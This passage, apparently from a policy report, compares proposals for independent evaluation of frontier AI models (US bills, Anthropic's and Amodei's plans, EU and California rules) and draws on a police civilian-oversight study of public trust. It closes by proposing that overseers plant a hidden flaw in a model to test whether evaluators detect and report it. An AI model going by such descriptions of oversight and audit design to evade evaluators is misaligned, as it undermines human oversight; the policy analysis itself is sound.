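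| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom companies could pay | Only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Anthropic has said it will revise it |
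| Amodei's plan | Outside testers, and evaluators inside companies | The government could block risky training | Outline of legislation |
| White House accord | Auditors that the companies hire | The pledges are voluntary | Six companies have signed |

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, praising the SAFE AI Act for bringing in "an outside set of eyes". Having evaluators inside the company would make it harder to hide a model from them. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so they could hardly apply before mid-2028. Congress has also moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, including one that would require outside audits of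 advanced AI developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to embed outside evaluators, but these would not be government staff, and no study has tested whether either arrangement changes public trust. Amodei's plan also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Evaluators could benefit from that time, since Apollo had only three days with Astra.

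Developers also meet suspicion when they propose rules for their own oversight. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's October draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised changes after safety advocates attacked the draft. Amodei's November plan gave the government more power, and David Sacks then called the plan "regulatory capture". Legislators can avoid some of this suspicion if they write the evaluators' rules themselves.

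The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but lets the developers do this work themselves. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to using qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

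California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad. Illinois will not require independent audits until 2028.

### What civilian oversight does for the police

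Many people distrust the police, so policing offers a test of whether adding an independent body raises trust. Some American cities have civilian review boards, which examine complaints against officers independently of the police department. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?*, ran a survey experiment with 2,503 American adults in August 2024.

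All participants read about an officer accused of misconduct. Some read only that the police chief had cleared the officer or found misconduct. Others also read that a civilian board had investigated independently and agreed or disagreed with the chief. Participants then rated whether the investigation was fair and whether they would trust the chief, and the board if there was one, to decide fairly in future.

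On average, adding a board did not make the investigation seem fairer. It did help among people who strongly disliked the police, the group most like people who doubt AI companies. Among people who felt warmly towards the police, it made no difference or slightly reduced confidence.

A board that agreed with the chief did not significantly raise trust in the chief. When a board found misconduct after the chief had cleared the officer, trust in the chief fell by 0.31 standard deviations. Trust in the board was also lower when the two disagreed than when they agreed, by 0.15 standard deviations when only the board found misconduct and by 0.39 when only the board cleared the officer.

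Reactions differed by political ideology, which these averages don't show. Liberals trusted the board more when it alone found misconduct, while moderates and conservatives trusted it less. Strong conservatives preferred a board that cleared an officer whom the chief had blamed. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people cared more about the outcome than about which institution reached it.

Chiefs who found misconduct by their own officers also earned more trust, which fits the earlier point that reporting bad news makes a source more credible. The same logic explains why a board lost the most trust when it alone cleared an officer. Many participants probably thought it served the police it was meant to oversee.

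Schiff and colleagues treat the fall in trust after a disagreement as a drawback of civilian oversight, and for a police chief it is. But if the chief wrongly cleared an officer, the public should trust the chief less. Likewise, an AI evaluator that contradicts a developer may be doing its job even if trust in the industry falls. The study is also a limited guide to AI because participants read one short story about an unnamed board, while a real body could earn a reputation over many cases. Participants who said their own community had a board saw the process as somewhat fairer, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

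### Secrecy, partisanship and unearned trust

Developers can fairly object that full openness would expose trade secrets, help thieves steal a model, or teach people how to make weapons. Brundage and colleagues suggest solutions from other industries, such as letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive files on company premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public then has to trust those few people. But evaluators could withhold a test's sensitive contents, such as questions about biological weapons, and still publish who chose the evaluator, what the contract allows, which criteria applied and whether the model met them.

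A government evaluator can become partisan, or look partisan, as the CDC did after its leadership changed. A presidential appointee, the Director of National Intelligence, already chairs the Super Intelligence Force, as the administration calls the body that agreed the White House deadlines with the companies. Criteria set in law would be harder for a new president to change than an agency's. A second evaluator appointed by a different authority would also help, because people who distrust one might believe the other. None of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws, so states could keep their own checks. However, the police study suggests that if the two evaluators disagreed, many people would probably side with the verdict they preferred.

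Some critics will reject any evaluation. Barker and colleagues found that observers' approval did little to reassure the most hardened election skeptics, and no design for an AI evaluation is likely to do better. Adding features until those critics are satisfied would be a mistake, because each feature takes time and money, and some would weaken the tests. Evaluators can more realistically hope to persuade the large group that wants independent review and hasn't yet decided whom to believe.

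The same features can also mislead. If the second evaluator in the earlier example looked independent but would report a danger only 20% of the time, the doubter's confidence after a pass should be 35% but would instead be about 52%, with the extra 17 points being unearned trust. Cryptocurrency exchanges gained some unearned trust from "proof of reserves", and a developer could gain it by hiring a respected firm for a narrow review.

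The best protection is to measure how often evaluators report the problems that exist. Besides re-checks like Gujarat's, an overseer could give evaluators a model containing a flaw planted by its makers, without telling the evaluators about it, and publish whether they found and reported it. The result would apply only to flaws of that kind, but doubters could compare the observed rate with their own guess about whether the evaluator would report bad news.
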